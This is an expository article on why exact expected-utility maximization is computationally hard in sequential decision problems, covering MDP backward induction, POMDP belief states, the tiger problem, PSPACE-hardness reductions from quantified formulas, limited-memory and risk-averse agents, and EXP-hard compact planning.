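# Why exact expected-utility maximization is intractable in sequential decision problems

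## Sequential decisions, hidden states and measures of difficulty

Expected-utility maximization is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence. An agent assigns a utility U(x) to each possible outcome x and takes the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes of P(x | a) · U(x), where P(x | a) is the probability of x given a. For one choice from a short list of actions, this is simple arithmetic. In a sequential decision problem, the agent chooses repeatedly, and early choices change what it can do and know later. The value of an action therefore depends on how well the agent will act afterward, so the agent has to compare whole plans, and the number of plans can grow far beyond what any computer could check.

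Whether some shortcut always avoids that comparison is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The answer depends heavily on what the agent can see. If it always sees the full state of its world, and the states are few enough to list, a method from the 1950s finds the best plan quickly. If part of the world is hidden, exact maximization over a fixed number of steps is as hard as a very large class of problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm. If the number of steps is also unlimited, no algorithm can determine in general how good the best plan is.

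### Planning when the state is visible

The basic model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

- a finite set S of states of the world;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
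- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff of taking action a in state s.

The agent sees the current state before each choice. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Utility in this model is a sum of rewards, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the sum runs. With a finite horizon H, the agent maximizes the expected value of

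r(1) + γ · r(2) + γ² · r(3) + … + γ^(H−1) · r(H),

where r(k) is the reward at step k. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied once more; setting it to 1 gives the plain sum. With an infinite horizon, a discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite. It has the same effect as a constant chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the run ends there.

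A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations the agent may have. Its expected utility is the expected value of the sum above when the agent follows the policy. In an MDP, the agent needs only the current state and the number of steps left to choose well. Even so, with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 3¹⁰⁰ policies that use only this information, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

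Backward induction, also called dynamic programming, avoids going through them. It starts at the end. Write V(t, s) for the best expected utility the agent can get from state s with t steps to go. On the last step there is no future to think about, so V(1, s) is just the largest R(s, a). For every earlier step,

V(t, s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · V(t−1, s′) ].

The agent fills in a table for one step to go, uses it to fill in the table for two, and continues back to the present, recording in each cell the action that attained the maximum. The recorded actions make up the best policy. The example with 5 × 10⁴⁷ policies takes about 3,000 multiplications (10 steps × 10 states × 3 actions × 10 possible next states). This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so a single number can stand in for every plan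 that passes through that state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the general running time as of order K⁴ when the states, actions and steps each number at most K.

An infinite horizon with discount factor γ is barely harder to solve. The agent repeats the same recursion until no table entry changes by more than ε from one round to the next. The policy that is greedy with respect to the last table then loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible policy. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18.

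The method is fast relative to the number of states, which can be enormous. A world with a hundred independent yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, roughly 10³⁰, although a page of text could describe it. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that although MDPs can be solved efficiently in theory, this had not yet led to practical algorithms for large ones.

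### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models problems in which the agent receives observations but never sees the state itself. For example, a robot in an office building cannot always tell one corridor from another, and a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease. A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and an observation function to the four parts of an MDP. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought the world to state s′.

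The history now matters because a single observation may fit many states, and what the agent did and saw ten steps ago may help to tell them apart. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps. If there are 3 actions and 2 possible observations per step, there are 6¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, or about 60 million.

Probability theory offers a way to compress a history without losing anything useful. The belief state b is the agent's probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has done and seen; b(s) is the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

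b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · [ Σ over s of T(s, a, s′) · b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b).

The bracketed term is the predicted probability that the agent is in s′ after it moves but before it observes anything. The factor in front scales this prediction by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four cells in a row. The agent recognizes the third cell, the goal, when it arrives there, but cannot tell the other three apart. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and walls at the ends keep the agent in place. Suppose the agent starts with equal probability on each of the three ordinary cells and moves east. Before it observes anything, its probabilities for the four cells are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. If it then does not observe the goal, the third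 probability drops to zero and the others rise in proportion, giving 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not observe the goal, it assigns probability 0.74 to the last cell.

Once an agent has computed its belief correctly, the rest of its history has nothing to add about the current state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose "states" are beliefs, and backward induction applies to it in principle:

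V(t, b) = max over a of [ Σ over s of b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ over o of Pr(o | a, b) · V(t−1, b′) ],

with b′ the updated belief for that action and observation. The difficulty is the size of the table. Beliefs form a continuum, so no one can list them all. Listing only those the agent could actually reach from its starting belief may take as many entries as there are histories, which is exponential in the number of steps. Laying a fine grid over the beliefs and rounding to it takes a number of grid points exponential in the number of states. The literature has names for both obstacles, the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality.

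### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from the same paper by Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The two arrangements are equally likely. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger and the prize are again placed at random.

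Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one listen, the agent is 85% sure which door hides the tiger, but the expected reward for opening the other door is still negative, at 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. If the second listen disagrees, the two cancel and the probability returns to one half.

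When one step remains, opening a door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability that the door is the right one, and listening is worth −1. Opening is therefore better when p exceeds 0.90. With two steps left, an agent that is not already certain should listen first, whatever its belief, because opening a door would scramble the doors and make listening the best choice for the last step.

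With three steps, an agent that starts with a belief of one half listens twice. If the two sounds agree, which happens with probability 0.745, it opens a door, for an expected reward of about 6.68. Otherwise it uses the last step to listen again. The plan's expected total is −2 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 2.72. The first listen is useful only because a second may follow, since it leaves the agent 85% confident, which is too low to justify opening a door. An agent that valued each listen only by whether it justified opening a door immediately would therefore assign the first no value.

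For a long run with discounting, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two, then open the other door. The required lead rises to five if each listen is right only 65% of the time.

The POMDP model treats actions that gather information like any other action. Listening carries an immediate penalty and changes beliefs, and the recursion compares its value with that of opening a door. This uniform treatment accounts for much of the model's appeal, and also for much of the difficulty of solving it, since the value of information depends on every later decision that might use it.

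### Four different tasks

"Solving" a POMDP can mean several things, and hardness results apply to some of them and not to others.

The most demanding task is to find the best policy and write it out in full. For some problems this policy is long, because it must cover every history the agent may have. An agent in the middle of a decision only has to find the best next action, and it can plan again after the next observation.

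Complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions, so their results mostly concern the threshold problem of deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected utility v, without having to produce the policy. For the three-step tiger problem, the answer is yes for v = 2 and no for v = 3.

Choosing the best next action is no easier than settling the threshold problem, at least for finite horizons. Suppose someone had a fast method for finding that action. Given any POMDP and any v, they could add an opening move in which the agent either accepts a sure reward of v and stops, or goes on to the original problem. Going on is better exactly when the best policy is worth more than v, so the method would also solve the threshold problem. (Lowering the sure reward by less than the smallest possible gap between two values turns this into a test for "at least v".) Conversely, with a fast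 method for the threshold problem, an agent could fix each possible first action in turn, find its value by binary search, and choose the action with the highest value.

The last task is to find a near-optimal policy, one whose expected utility is within a stated margin ε of the best. In the three-step tiger problem, listening three times has an expected utility of −3 and the best policy has 2.72, so listening three times is near-optimal only if ε is at least 5.72. Accepting a margin sometimes makes planning much easier and sometimes makes no difference, so a hardness result for exact planning does not automatically apply to near-optimal planning.

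### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how its running time or memory grows with n, the length of the input. Growth like n² or n⁴ is polynomial, and theorists treat it as the mark of a tractable problem. Growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter most here:

- **P**: problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- **NP**: problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.
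- **PSPACE**: problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP**: problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in n.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP problems with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

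Each class in the list contains the ones before it. A problem in P is in NP because the checker can solve it without needing a proof. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every short proof in turn, reusing the same memory. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and if it repeats one, it loops forever. Any computation that finishes therefore does so within exponential time, so PSPACE lies inside EXP.

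Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would give one for X. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A PSPACE-hard problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

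*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies these planning problems by complexity. MDP planning over a listed set of states is P-complete, so it is tractable, but parallel computers probably can't speed it up much. If the agent gets no observations and must fix its actions in advance, the problem is NP-complete. With partial observations over a finite horizon, it is PSPACE-complete.

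Undecidable problems lie beyond all these classes, because no algorithm solves them correctly on all inputs, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Proofs of undecidability do not depend on any unproved assumption.

A proof that a problem is PSPACE-hard needs no such assumption either, but concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem requires assuming that P differs from PSPACE. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP. The proof uses a program D that takes the text of another program, of length n, runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, and returns the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can compute the same thing, because D returns a different answer when given that program's text (padded with blanks, if necessary, so that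 2ⁿ steps are enough for the program to finish). At least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP is therefore strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Whether P equals NP and whether P equals PSPACE are both open questions. A proof that P ≠ NP would settle both, since PSPACE contains NP. A proof that P = NP would still leave open the possibility that PSPACE is larger, so a PSPACE-hard problem is an even less promising target for a fast algorithm than an NP-complete one.

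Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear on this question but do not settle it. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Lower bounds that assume the hypothesis, including some for near-optimal planning, now rest on a false premise. On 23 November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the central case is the permanent, a relative of the determinant, which needs more than polynomially many such operations. This does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary algorithms can do more than add and multiply.

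Experts disagree about how close a proof is. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. He would not guess whether a proof was a day or a year away. Fortnow, writing on 3 December, also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Until there is one, the statement that no polynomial-time algorithm plans exactly in every finite-horizon POMDP needs the condition "unless P = PSPACE".

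### What a hardness result rules out

Hardness concerns how worst-case running time grows with input size. An algorithm's worst-case running time at size n is its time on the slowest input of that size. If the usual assumptions hold, a hardness result implies that every correct algorithm has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial. No single POMDP is hard in this sense, because a trivial program can print the stored answer for the tiger problem or any other fixed instance.

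An agent can therefore do well in practice on a problem that is hard in theory, if the cases it meets are not the hard ones. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or that P ≠ NP might be true while existing solvers handle the problems people care about. The refuted hypothesis is a recent example of this gap between theory and practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm behind the refutation will ever beat the satisfiability solvers already in everyday use, even though that algorithm has the better guarantee.

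Exact POMDP planning also ran into trouble early in practice. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm, though faster than its predecessors, became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. With approximate methods, they found a very good solution to a corridor problem with 89 states.

The tiger problem is easy because many different histories lead to the same belief, which has little to do with its having only two states. The agent's belief after any sequence of listens depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. After n steps it can therefore hold at most 2n + 1 different beliefs, and backward induction over those is quick. The same would be true of any family of POMDPs in which the number of reachable beliefs grew only polynomially. In a family that no fast algorithm can solve, the number of distinct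 reachable beliefs must therefore grow faster than any polynomial.

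## Why finite-horizon planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard

In the tiger problem, one small number summarizes everything the agent has heard. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis construct POMDPs that allow no such summary. They turn a logical formula into a POMDP in which some policy succeeds with certainty exactly when the formula is true. A fast planner could therefore quickly decide whether such formulas are true, and every problem in PSPACE reduces to that decision.

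### Quantified formulas

The formulas in question look like this:

there is an x such that, for every y, (x or y) and (not x or not y).

The variables x and y can be true or false. Each bracket is a clause, which holds if at least one of its entries is true, and all clauses must hold at once. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) describes such a formula as a game. One player sets the "exists" variables and an opponent sets the "for all" variables, in the order of the formula, and each sees the moves made so far. The first player wins if every clause holds at the end. The formula is true if the first player has a strategy that wins against every reply.

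The example is false because the opponent can always give y the same value the first player gave x. If both are true, the second clause fails, and if both are false, the first clause fails. If the quantifiers are swapped ("for every y there is an x"), the first player chooses x after seeing y and wins by giving it the opposite value.

Testing the truth of these formulas is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. It is PSPACE-hard because a short formula with alternating quantifiers can describe an exponentially long computation. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory may run for 2ᵏ steps. It gets from configuration A to configuration B in 2ᵏ steps if there is a halfway configuration M such that, for each of the two stretches A to M and M to B, it gets across in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Repeating this k times reduces the claim to single steps. The phrase "for each" lets one copy of the remaining text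 cover both halves, so the formula grows by a modest amount each time instead of doubling.

### From a formula to a POMDP

In the POMDP, the agent takes the part of the first player, and coin flips replace the opponent. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, a slightly simplified version of the construction runs as follows:

- Chance picks one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m. The agent never observes which one.
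- The variables come up in the order of the formula. At an "exists" variable, the agent chooses between two actions, "true" and "false". At a "for all" variable, its action has no effect; a fair coin sets the value, and the agent observes the result.
- When a value makes the picked clause true, a bit in the state switches from 0 to 1 and stays there. The agent does not observe this bit.
- After the last variable, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the bit is 1. There are no other rewards.

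The state holds only the picked clause, the bit, the position in the list of variables and the latest value. For 100 clauses and 40 variables, that makes about 16,400 states. A state that held the values of all 40 variables would need about a trillion. Only the agent's history contains the full assignment, so the POMDP stays small enough for the translation to run in polynomial time. The run is also short, because the original construction spends two steps on each variable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in their *Erratum*, corrected its horizon from 2m + 2 to 2n + 2, where m is the number of clauses and n is the number of variables.

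A policy for this POMDP is equivalent to a strategy for the first player, because it chooses each "exists" value based on the coin flips so far. The agent's observations give it no information about which clause was picked. If the formula is true, a winning strategy satisfies every clause, including the picked one, however the coins land, so an agent that follows it gets the reward with probability 1.

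Now suppose the formula is false and contains k "for all" variables. Against any strategy, at least one sequence of coin flips leaves at least one clause false. That sequence comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ, and chance has picked the false clause with probability 1/m. No policy can therefore be worth more than

1 − 1/(m · 2ᵏ).

The answer to the threshold problem with v = 1 is thus "yes" exactly when the formula is true, so the threshold problem is PSPACE-hard.

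The proof depends on hiding from the agent which clause chance has picked. Because the agent doesn't know the clause, it has to make all the clauses hold together, which makes planning as hard as deciding whether the formula is true. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to make that one hold, and the problem would be an ordinary MDP with a few thousand states, which backward induction would solve quickly.

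The agent may also have to plan for a very large number of beliefs. Partway through the run, it considers all m clauses equally likely and can work out from the values so far which of them already hold, so its belief amounts to a list of those clauses. If a formula contains the clauses (x₁ or z₁), (x₂ or z₂) and so on up to (x₂₀ or z₂₀), and the agent sets all the x variables first, it can reach 2²⁰ different lists, more than a million. Each may require a different plan for the rest of the run.

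### The example worked through

The false formula above has two clauses and one coin flip. Suppose the agent sets x to true. The clause (x or y) now holds, and (not x or not y) holds only if y turns out false. If the coin makes y false, both clauses hold and the agent always gets the reward. If the coin makes y true, only the first clause holds, so the agent gets the reward only if chance picked that clause, which happens with probability 1/2. The expected reward is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4.

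By symmetry, setting x to false also gives 3/4, as does any random choice between the two. Every policy for this POMDP therefore has value 3/4, which equals the general bound for m = 2 and k = 1.

If the coin sets y before the agent chooses x, the agent sets x to the opposite of y and the value rises to 1. Only the order of the coin flip and the agent's choice has changed. If the agent chooses x before the coin sets y but can see which clause chance picked, the value is also 1, even though the formula is false, because the agent sets x to true for the first clause and to false for the second.

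### How small the difference can be

A false formula can have a value extremely close to 1. For example, "for every y₁, …, y₂₀, (y₁ or … or y₂₀)" is false because all twenty variables may be false, but the coin flips produce that outcome less than once in a million runs. With 50 clauses and 20 coin flips, the general upper bound on a false formula's value is 1 minus about 2 in 100 million.

The reduction therefore proves that exact planning is hard without proving the same for near-optimal planning. An agent that accepted a loss of one part in a thousand would not need to know whether the value was 1 or 0.999999, and a planner good enough for that agent might be useless for testing formulas. (A stronger reduction closes this gap.)

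### Why polynomial memory is enough

When the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the description, the problem is in PSPACE as well as PSPACE-hard, because backward induction over beliefs can run without storing a table of beliefs.

The algorithm tries each action in turn. For each observation that might follow, it updates the belief, calls itself on the shorter problem that remains, adds the returned value to a running total, and erases the rest of the calculation. After the last observation, it compares the total with the best one so far and keeps the larger. At any moment it stores only one path through the tree of possible futures, with a belief, a running total and a best total for each step on the path.

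In the earlier ten-step example with 60 million histories, the algorithm stores only about ten levels of intermediate results. At 100 steps, there are roughly 10⁷⁸ histories but only about a hundred levels. The algorithm would take far too long to be practical, but PSPACE limits only memory.

The numbers must also stay short. To avoid the repeated divisions in Bayes' rule, the algorithm can store unnormalized weights w instead of beliefs. The weight w(s) is the joint probability that the agent has made its observations and the world is now in state s. If every probability in the description is a multiple of 1/D, each step multiplies the denominator by at most D². After t steps, a weight needs roughly 2t · log₂ D binary digits, which is polynomial. The threshold problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = PSPACE.

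The condition on the horizon matters because a short input can specify a long horizon. The number 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but the recursion would need a million levels. Complexity theorists avoid this issue by measuring the horizon as if the input listed every step. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* and note that, to their knowledge, nobody has determined the complexity when the input gives the horizon in binary.

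The paper's own result concerns an agent with even less information. An adversary picks the starting state from a list, and the agent maximizes its expected reward in the worst case. Random choices now help. Suppose an adversary picks the clause in the example formula. An agent that sets x to true guarantees an expected reward of only 1/2, because the adversary will pick (not x or not y). If the agent sets x by a coin flip instead, its expected reward is 3/4 whichever clause the adversary picks.

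Brice and colleagues show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when the agent has no prior over its starting state, even though it may then need to randomize over enormous policies. With n possible starting states, a random mixture of at most n deterministic policies is always enough, and their algorithm never writes those policies out in full. It guesses each policy one action at a time, computes its value from every starting state, and erases the parts it has finished with.

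### Planning without observations

If the agent observes nothing, the threshold problem is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete. The agent has nothing to condition its actions on, so a deterministic policy is a list of H actions. That list is a short proof of a "yes" answer. To check it, an algorithm updates the probability distribution over states after each action and adds up the expected rewards, which takes about H · |S|² multiplications.

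When the agent receives observations, its plan becomes a tree of actions instead of a list. With 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 1,024 lists. If the agent also receives one of 2 observations between steps, it needs an action for each of 1,023 situations, which gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A policy written out in full can then be too long to serve as a short proof that a given value is achievable. Observations never lower the best value an agent can achieve, but they make that value harder to compute unless NP = PSPACE.

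The proof of NP-hardness uses the same construction without the "for all" variables. Chance picks a clause, and the agent sets every variable without seeing anything. The agent can reach a value of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, which is the satisfiability problem. Otherwise, every assignment fails at least one of the m clauses, so the value is at most 1 − 1/m. This margin of 1/m lacks the exponential factor in the earlier one because there are no coin flips.

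### Agents with limited memory

An agent might avoid the tree by ignoring most of its history. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and two colleagues classified finite-horizon problems with restrictions of this kind in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000). An earlier report by the same researchers, the *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), placed finite-horizon problems in classes ranging from nondeterministic logarithmic space, which lies inside P, to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and on how compactly the input describes the model.

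Finding the best policy for an agent whose action depends only on its latest observation is NP-hard, even when nothing in the world is random. Lusena and colleagues sketch why, using a process that steps through the clauses of a satisfiability problem one variable at a time. The agent observes only the current variable's name, and its action assigns that variable a value. If the value satisfies the clause, the process moves to the next clause. Otherwise, it moves to the next variable in the same clause, or ends in failure if none are left. Because the agent must respond the same way whenever it observes the same name, its policy is a single assignment to all the variables. The policy earns 1 if that assignment satisfies every clause, and 0 otherwise.

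The same process is trivial for an agent with memory, which can count its steps, work out which clause it is in, and call a variable true in one clause and false in the next. Limiting an agent's memory can therefore make an easy problem hard, even though planning with full memory is harder in general.

Ignoring earlier observations can also greatly reduce expected reward. In the three-step tiger problem, an agent that acts only on its latest observation can do no better than listening three times, for an expected total reward of −3, compared with 2.72 for an agent with full memory.

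Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied limited agents that may choose actions at random, over an infinite horizon with discounting. Random choice can help an agent without memory. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and moves the world to state 2, action B earns 1 in state 2 and moves it back, and the wrong action earns nothing and changes nothing. An agent that cannot observe or remember anything earns at most one reward by repeating a single action, but earns a reward half the time on average if it chooses by coin flip at every step.

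Finding the best single action to repeat is easy, since the agent can evaluate each in turn. Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best probabilities for choosing among actions is NP-hard. They use a graph in which every node has three neighbors. Each node is both a state and an action, and choosing a node moves the world there from any state. A policy assigns a probability to each node. Apart from a constant, its expected cost is the probability that two independent draws from the policy give the same node or two neighbors. Choosing evenly among k nodes, no two of which are neighbors, makes this probability 1/k, and a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the largest such set gives the minimum. Finding the best policy therefore also gives the size of that set, which is NP-hard to compute.

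Nobody had shown that these randomized problems lie in NP. Vlassis and colleagues found that they are at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, √c₁ + … + √cₙ, is at most a given whole number. The two sides may agree to so many digits that an ordinary calculator can't tell which is larger, and researchers had struggled to classify this problem for at least 35 years.

The table gives the complexity of the threshold problem for each kind of agent. Actions are deterministic unless the entry includes probabilities, and "finite" means a horizon polynomial in the input size.

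| What the action depends on | Horizon | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state, fully visible | Finite | P-complete | *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* |
| The whole history | Finite | PSPACE-complete | Lusena and colleagues |
| The latest observation and the step number | Finite | NP-complete | Lusena and colleagues |
| The latest observation | Finite | NP-complete | Lusena and colleagues |
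| The step number, with no observations | Finite | NP-complete | Lusena and colleagues |
| A memory of polynomial size | Infinite, discounted | NP-complete | Vlassis and colleagues |
| A memory of polynomial size, with probabilities | Infinite, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Vlassis and colleagues |
| The latest observation | Infinite, discounted | NP-complete | Vlassis and colleagues |
| The latest observation, with probabilities | Infinite, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Vlassis and colleagues |
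| Nothing: one action repeated | Infinite, discounted | In P | Vlassis and colleagues |
| Nothing: fixed probabilities repeated | Infinite, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Vlassis and colleagues |

The finite-horizon entries assume that the threshold can be any number or, equivalently, that rewards may be negative. If no reward is negative and the question is only whether the agent can expect more than zero, the problem is easy for an agent with full memory. It amounts to searching for a path through the states that leads to a reward with positive probability. For an agent that acts only on its latest observation, even this question is NP-complete, because every policy in the walk through the clauses earns exactly 0 or 1.

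### Agents that care about risk

Expected reward is only one way to rank policies, and an agent averse to risk may prefer a lower average with less spread. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, proved that such preferences do not remove the hardness. Besides the expected value, they consider three measures of a random total reward X:

- mean-variance, E[X] − λ · Var(X), which subtracts a penalty for spread;
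- conditional value-at-risk, the average of X over the worst fraction α of outcomes;
- entropic risk, (1/θ) · log E[exp(θX)], which penalizes bad outcomes when θ is negative.

Ranking policies by entropic risk with a negative θ gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility when the utility is −exp(θX), where X is the total reward. The hardness result therefore also applies to agents whose utility is a curved function of the total reward.

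The proof uses the fact that the reduction from formulas gives a single reward, either 0 or 1. A policy that wins with probability p receives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so any measure that depends only on the reward distribution is a function of p. The next table gives these functions for λ = 1, α = 1/2 and θ = −1, and their values for the false formula from the worked example, where every policy wins with probability 3/4.

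| Measure | Value at winning probability p | At p = 3/4 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | p | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mean-variance | p² | 0.56 | 1 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | the larger of 0 and 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Entropic risk | −log(1 − p + p/e) | 0.64 | 1 |

Each of the four measures reaches 1 only if the agent is certain to win. So under any of them, some policy scores at least 1 exactly when the formula is true.

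Latha and colleagues' general condition is that, for some payoff size, the measure never falls as p rises, and its value at p = 1 is a rational number strictly above its value at every smaller p. The finite-horizon threshold problem is PSPACE-hard for any measure that meets this condition. The theorem does not cover an agent that maximizes its median reward, because a 90% chance of winning and a certain win have the same median.

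For expected value, the recursive algorithm places the problem in PSPACE. The algorithm does not carry over directly to the other three measures, because the variance or the worst half of the outcomes depends on the whole distribution of total rewards and can't be computed as a weighted sum of the values after each observation. Latha and colleagues prove that the threshold problem is still decidable for these measures by rewriting it as a statement about real numbers that a general algorithm can check. They leave its exact complexity open, so planning with these measures may be harder than maximizing expected reward.

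## Planning problems proved to need exponential time

Exact planning in finite-horizon POMDPs takes more than polynomial time only if P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. Some other planning problems have been proved to take more than polynomial time without any such assumption, because they are EXP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an EXP-hard problem would give one for every problem in EXP, including the task of the program D, which no polynomial-time program can perform.

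The same argument shows how fast worst-case planning time must grow. D's task takes roughly 2ⁿ steps on inputs of length n. Suppose a reduction turns each such input into a planning problem of length at most n³. Then some planning problems of length N must take about 2^(N^(1/3)) steps, because otherwise translating the input and solving the resulting planning problem would take less time than D's task requires. A different reduction may give a different exponent, but the worst-case time always exceeds 2^(N^c) for some fixed c above 0.

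Planning problems can need exponential time for two main reasons. A short description may stand for an enormous number of states, or several decision makers may have to cooperate while seeing different things.

### Compact descriptions

Few real problems come with the list of states that backward induction needs. Thirty yes-or-no variables describe 2³⁰ states, about a billion. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (2001), describes each action by a condition for using it and a set of effects, each with its own trigger and probabilities. An action that reverses all thirty variables needs only sixty short rules, two per variable, but its transition table would have a billion rows. Backward induction still fills in a billion entries for every step, and each extra variable doubles the work.

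Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proves that deciding whether some plan in such a model reaches a goal with at least a given probability is EXP-complete in general. The problem is PSPACE-complete if plans are limited to polynomially many steps.

The short-run case resembles the formula game from the previous section, except that nothing has to be hidden from the agent. A compact model can store the value of every variable in the formula without growing much. Although the agent can see all these values, it still has to find a winning strategy.

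For long runs, exponential time is enough, because a planner can write out all the states and apply the usual methods to the list. To see why it is also necessary, picture the record of an exponentially long computation as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. The content of a square depends only on three squares in the row before it: the one in the same column and its two neighbors. A compact MDP can make an agent defend a claim about this grid:

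- The state names one square and a claimed content for it. The opening claim is that the last row contains the answer "yes".
- The agent names contents for the three earlier squares that would produce the claimed content.
- Chance picks one of the three, which becomes the new claim.
- When the claim reaches the top row, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it matches the computation's input.

If the answer is "yes", a truthful agent is certain to get the reward. If the answer is "no", the opening claim is false, and at least one of the three contents the agent names must also be false, because three true ones would have produced the true result. The random choices may land on false claims all the way to the top row, where the agent gets no reward because of the mismatch. The best policy is therefore worth exactly 1 if the answer is "yes" and less than 1 otherwise.

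About 200 variables are enough to name any square in a grid with 2¹⁰⁰ rows and columns. The agent sees the whole state at every step, but it would have to carry out the computation to know what the squares really contain. The proof applies only to exact planning, because the chance of exposing a false claim may be as small as 1 in 3^(2¹⁰⁰).

### Average reward and hidden variables

Rintanen shows that planning in compact MDPs is also EXP-complete when the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an infinite run. This criterion suits robots and software agents that work indefinitely, for which any choice of last step or discount factor would be arbitrary.

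Rintanen's proof uses a game that Littman had also used. Two players take turns reversing the values of their own variables in a logical formula, and whoever first makes the formula true wins. Players can switch a variable back and forth, so a game can pass through exponentially many positions, whereas the quantified-formula game soon ends because each variable gets a value only once.

In the MDP, the agent plays one side and chance plays the other by reversing variables at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step until chance wins, and nothing after that. A strategy that never loses gives an average reward of 1. If no such strategy exists, every strategy the agent could use loses to some sequence of opposing moves. Random moves have at least a small probability of producing that sequence, so the average falls below 1.

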